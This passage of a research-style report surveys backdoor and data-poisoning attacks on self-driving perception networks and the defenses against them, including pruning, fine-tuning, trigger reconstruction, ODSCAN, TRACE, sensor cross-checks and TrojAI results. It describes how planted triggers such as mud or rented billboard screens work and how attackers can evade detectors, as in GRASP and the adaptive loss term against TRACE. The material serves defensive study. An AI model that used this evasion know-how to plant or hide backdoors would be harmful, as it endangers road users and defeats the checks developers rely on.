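The movement of traffic could explain the 55%, and the overall figure of 59% looks harmless. Only the breakdown by intersection shows that the network can identify the color almost perfectly at three of them without seeing a lamp. The developer could then cover other parts of those images one at a time. Covering the screen should reduce the share of correct guesses to about 55%.

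This shows that the data contain the correlation, but not whether the driving network relies on it. To find out, the developer needs to test the network on images without the correlation. Recordings of the same three intersections from before the attacker rented the screens would show the same lamps without the pictures. Digitally swapping the pictures between red and green images would be a stronger test because it reproduces the attack. The developer could also add the swapped images to the training set with their correct labels, so that the pictures no longer predict the color.

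Testing on intersections absent from the network's training data, a common precaution, could miss the attack. If those intersections have no screens, the network can still identify the signal from the lamps and may score well. Collecting data in more places has the same weakness. The most useful additional recordings come from the poisoned intersections, at times when the screens show something else.

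The comparison would also raise false alarms, because pedestrian signals and lamps for neighboring lanes reveal the color too. The developer would have to cover them or inspect the intersections where they are visible. An attacker could make the pictures match the light only 80% of the time, which would be harder to notice but would also make the network less likely to rely on them. No known study has tried this comparison on poisoned driving data.

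### Fine-tuning

If the training data are no longer available, or the network came from someone else, the developer can try to repair the network itself. One way is to fine-tune it on trusted images, usually in small steps so that it keeps its normal abilities.

Zhang and colleagues used clean data to fine-tune a LaneATT detector that carried the BadLANE mud backdoor. The attack success rate started at about 94% and fell by 3.45 points after 25 passes through the data and by 7.41 points after 50. DBALD also tested 50 passes on LaneATT, and the success rate of its attack fell from 74.19% to 63.68%.

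Corrected for what a failed attack scores, these figures mean that BadLANE lost roughly 18% of its effect and DBALD at most a quarter.

Fine-tuning on clean images is a weak defense. The false rule about mud does not increase the loss on images without mud, so training changes the weights behind that rule only as a side effect. Adding images with mud and correct lane labels would penalize the rule directly, but the developer would have to know that mud is the trigger.

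Fine-tuning on new recordings from the poisoned city could even strengthen a billboard backdoor if the attacker's screens were still running. The developer would trust those images because their labels are correct.

### Pruning

Pruning removes neurons that seem to have no useful function. The developer runs clean images through the network, measures each neuron's average activity, and deletes the least active neurons first. The idea is that neurons responsible for the backdoor stay inactive until the trigger appears. In fine-pruning, the developer then fine-tunes the remaining network.

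The table shows results for LaneATT. In both studies, the researchers pruned a layer of 512 neurons.

| Attack | Neurons removed | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadLANE | 0 | 95.48% | 94.45% |
| BadLANE | 75 | 90.36% | 92.30% |
| BadLANE | 100 | 79.29% | 83.86% |
| BadLANE | 125 | 30.10% | 62.44% |
| BadLANE | 150 | 8.10% | 32.99% |
| DBALD | 0 | 74.20% | 74.19% |
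| DBALD | 400 | 21.19% | 15.87% |

In both cases the detector became useless before the backdoor disappeared. A working detector unaffected by the mud would score higher than BadLANE's 32.99%, so that figure reflects a network that can barely find lanes rather than one that has been repaired. DBALD's 15.87% probably has the same explanation. Removing 50 neurons from the DBALD network, a more realistic amount, lowered the attack's success rate only to 73.67%.

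Han and colleagues tested pruning as a defense on an SCNN detector. If it worked, the detector's accuracy on images with cones should rise. In the attack with redrawn labels, it started at 70.47% and never exceeded 70.66%. After they removed 400 of the pruned layer's 1,024 neurons, it was 63.35%, and accuracy on clean images had dropped from 94.40% to 77.70%. Pruning also failed against the hidden version of their attack.

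None of these three attacks was designed to survive fine-tuning or pruning, so an attacker who prepared for these defenses might do even better. Pruning also seems poorly suited to defending against scene poisoning. If the developer measures neuron activity on images from the poisoned city, the neurons that respond to the billboards will be active, so pruning will keep them.

### Reconstructing the trigger

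Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, starts from the finished network and a few clean images. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes it as a search for one change that makes the network assign all those images to a chosen class. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, represents the change by a mask $m$, which sets where and how strongly to alter the image, and a pattern $\Delta$, which sets the new colors. For each class $t$ it minimizes

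$$\sum_i L\Big(f\big((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\Delta\big),\,t\Big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when the altered images all receive label $t$. The second term penalizes a large mask, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Making a network classify any sign as a speed-limit sign normally requires repainting much of the sign, but if the network has a backdoor, a change the size of a sticky note may be enough.

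The developer repeats the search for every class and looks for an unusually small mask. Neural Cleanse gives each mask an anomaly index, which is its distance from the median size divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. If the median mask covers 100 pixels, the median distance is 10 pixels and one class's mask covers only 30 pixels, that mask's index is $70/14.8$, or about 4.7, which is above the usual limit of 2.

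A developer with a reconstructed trigger can paste it onto clean images, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the network on the resulting images. This gives the network examples that contradict the planted correlation, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

Lane detection has no classes to search one by one. An attacker could teach the detector to shift lanes by any distance, rotate them by any angle or delete them, so the developer doesn't know which output to search for. Even if the developer searched for a patch that moves lanes by 60 pixels, there would be no patches for other classes to compare it with. A small patch might not indicate a backdoor, because it could be an adversarial example that also works on clean detectors, such as the road patterns of Sato and Chen.

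Han and colleagues rejected STRIP for the same reason. STRIP blends the suspicious image with several clean ones and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. A strong trigger tends to produce the same class in every blend, while the predicted class varies for an ordinary image. A version for lanes could measure how far the detected lines move, but blending two road images also changes which lines are in the picture.

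### Ordinary objects and natural triggers

Reese and colleagues say that trigger reconstruction assumes the trigger is consistent and small in terms of the network's features. Real objects can violate both assumptions. BEAGLE finds that a method that works against one attack may fail against another, which is a problem for developers who don't know which attack to look for.

Some evidence suggests that reconstruction can work when the trigger is an ordinary object. In a 2024 competition, entrants tried to reconstruct triggers planted in an image classifier, and 100 people then tried to identify each trigger from its reconstruction, choosing among eight options. With FEUD, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, 85% recognized a fork, 88% a sandwich and 76% a donut, but only 3% recognized an apple. FEUD mostly failed when the trigger was a texture such as elephant skin or wood grain. Mud on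 a road has no definite shape, so it might be more like those textures than like a fork.

Clean networks also contain natural triggers, which cause false alarms. To reduce these, Ex-Ray, a method from the same program, compares the features changed by a reconstructed trigger with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely coincide, it classifies the trigger as natural. This improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. A carmaker may still have reason to retrain a network with a natural trigger, since a car that ignores people with umbrellas is dangerous even if nobody planted the flaw.

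Attackers can adapt to trigger reconstruction as well. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, which changes how the network responds near the trigger so that gradient-based searches no longer find it, without making the backdoor less effective. Their theoretical analysis links how detectable a backdoor is to how many variations of the trigger activate it. A physical trigger has to tolerate changes in distance, angle and light, which should make it easier to detect, so a road attacker might have less freedom to evade reconstruction this way.

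### Scanners for object detectors

Reconstruction takes much longer for object detectors. With 80 kinds of object, there are 6,320 ways a trigger could make the detector mistake one kind for another, and each image contains thousands of candidate boxes that the trigger might affect. In one TrojAI test with a ten-minute limit per network, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours.

Django, a scanner for object detectors, gives more weight in its search to the boxes that are easiest to flip. ODSCAN first uses a few clean images to select the most likely pairs of original and target class. It then places a trial trigger near an object, adjusts it for a few steps to push all the boxes toward the target class, and continues with only the boxes that respond strongly. It also lets the trigger take different polygonal shapes, since a real patch needn't be square. A scan takes a few hundred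 seconds.

ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy on 304 clean and 290 backdoored detectors, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification. In TrojAI's harder object-detection round, it scored an AUROC of 0.926. AUROC is the probability that the scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

These results depend heavily on the kind of attack. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) found that ODSCAN classified every network as benign in its tests, which included the SPONGE and BLINDING attacks. Both attacks involve objects of every class, so they don't fit ODSCAN's search for one class that turns into another. ODSCAN also assumed a single-color patch, but some triggers were chessboard patterns. Raising the number of search steps from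 30 to 100 did not help.

### Tests on incoming images

A run-time check examines each image for a trigger while the network is in use. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which needs only the object detector's output, whereas Django and ODSCAN need its weights and training data.

TRACE makes two kinds of altered copies of the image. For the first, it faintly blends in different backgrounds and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. Confidence in a real car or bird changes with its surroundings, but confidence in a phantom object created by a trigger hardly changes. Confidence in stop signs is also very stable, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures to avoid flagging real signs.

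When a trigger hides an object, the detector draws no box around it that could be measured, so TRACE pastes a picture of a stop sign at different places in the image. The detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply near the trigger. If the sign covers the trigger completely, the detector finds the sign again and may also find the hidden objects. TRACE combines the results of both tests into one score and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

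TRACE averaged an AUROC of 0.897 across seven attacks, three detectors and three image datasets, including synthetic traffic signs. An adapted version of STRIP averaged between 0.53 and 0.57, depending on the detector and dataset. TRACE's AUROC was lower, between 0.75 and 0.82, on everyday photographs where the trigger was a natural combination of features, such as a person with an umbrella.

The researchers also tested TRACE against an attacker who knows how it works and controls the training. This attacker adds a term to the training loss that makes images with and without the trigger give similar results on both tests. The table shows TRACE's AUROC and the attack success rate as the weight of that term increases.

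| Attack | Low weight | Medium weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | 0.942, 97.5% | 0.747, 84.3% | 0.620, 73.3% |
| Vanishing object | 0.851, 89.3% | 0.576, 75.2% | 0.594, 58.3% |
| Misread object | 0.929, 94.7% | 0.702, 81.0% | 0.614, 68.1% |

The researchers conclude that evading TRACE weakens the attack too much, but this seems too optimistic for attacks that make objects vanish. When the loss term for evading TRACE had medium weight, TRACE did little better than guessing, while the attack still worked three-quarters of the time. If misses were independent, the detector would have an 18% chance of missing the object in all of any given six frames, and six misses are enough for Baidu's Apollo software to drop a track. However, an attacker who supplies only data could not add this term to the loss.

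TRACE is also slow for a car. With the recommended settings, the detector processes about 80 altered copies of each image. At five milliseconds per copy, that takes 0.4 seconds, during which a typical camera records 12 more frames. False alarms are another problem. TRACE's average results on a balanced test set would be consistent with catching 88% of triggered images and wrongly flagging 12% of clean ones. At those rates, a camera recording 30 images a second would cause three to four false alarms a second. A car couldn't brake for each of them, but a developer could collect flagged images from the fleet and look for recurring objects.

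The billboard attack would need a different test, because its trigger is part of the background. The car could classify the traffic light twice, once from the whole scene and once from a tight crop around the lamp. If the answers differed, it could treat the color as unknown and slow down.

General-purpose vision-language models have not proved to be a simple alternative. DBALD tested whether Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, could find anomalies in a sample of 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of images with cones and 3% of those with mud. The paper doesn't report how often the model flagged clean images, so even these low rates may not reflect any ability to recognize the triggers. Cones and mud are common on roads, and an image alone doesn't show that a particular network reacts to them. The test used stored images, not live driving.

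### Cross-checks with maps and other sensors

A car can also compare the network's output with information that the attacker did not poison. If a detailed map puts the lane line 1.8 meters to the car's left and the lane detector puts it at 0.9 meters, the software can treat one of them as unreliable. This check can catch a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger, but it requires an accurate estimate of the car's position and an up-to-date map. Maps are especially likely to be wrong at roadworks, where cones are common.

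A map can show where a traffic light is, but not its current color. Some intersections broadcast the color by radio, which would let the car check its reading directly. At other intersections, the car can check whether cross traffic is moving. LiDAR can confirm that a pedestrian or vehicle is present, provided its own detector was trained on labels that the attacker couldn't change. The attacks on fusion networks showed that adding a second sensor offers little protection when the network learns from the same poisoned labels.

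No known published study has run a poisoned perception network in a complete driving system and measured how often maps or separately trained sensors prevented a crash. These checks also need to be tested against attackers who plan for them, for example by shifting a lane by slightly less than the difference the check allows.

### Results of the TrojAI program

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI program in 2019 and published the program's final report in January 2026. Research teams submitted detection software, and testers ran it on hidden collections of clean and backdoored networks. The test rounds covered image classification, object detection, language models, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, but not lane detection.

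The teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running the network on any images. It is fast, but it works best on small networks and needs similar clean and poisoned networks for comparison. Trigger reconstruction was arguably more successful, especially on larger networks. In the object-detection rounds, the best reconstruction methods had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93.

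Those scores came from networks with strong, planted backdoors. When testers ran the four leading language-model detectors on 12 networks with less reliable backdoors, some scores fell sharply from a perfect 1.0, in the worst case to about chance. In an earlier language task, scores fell only slightly. This matters for driving because many physical triggers are much less reliable than digital ones. Detectors also tended to overfit to the conditions of each round, and adapting a method to a new kind of task took considerable work.

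The program added repair as a goal in its second phase, starting in 2022. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the network remains unsolved, and that developers cannot be certain a repaired network is clean. The program initially left out methods for finding poisoned training data, so its results provide little evidence about the data stage, where scene poisoning is easiest to find.

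### Standards and law

The main standards and rules for driving AI do not specify a backdoor test for perception networks. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, describes defenses such as filtering training data and reconstructing triggers, but does not set a test or a passing score.

UNECE Regulation 155, a United Nations rule on vehicle cybersecurity, has been mandatory for all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. The United States does not apply it. A manufacturer must have an approved system for managing cyber risks, including risks from suppliers, and must test its security measures before a vehicle type can be approved. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulated software and compromised updates but doesn't name poisoned training data. A manufacturer could include poisoning in its risk assessment and test for it, but the regulation doesn't specify such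 a test.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it define safety requirements for their datasets and show that the data meet them. A check for irrelevant cues that predict labels would fit well into that process. But the specification deals mainly with unintended errors and leaves most questions about deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards such as ISO/SAE 21434.

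Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the provision that addresses the problem most directly, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", but doesn't say how to test them. However, Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by certain other EU laws, including the approval rules for motor vehicles, from most of the Act's requirements. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those vehicle laws. Article 15 therefore affects carmakers only through whatever the Commission includes in those rules.
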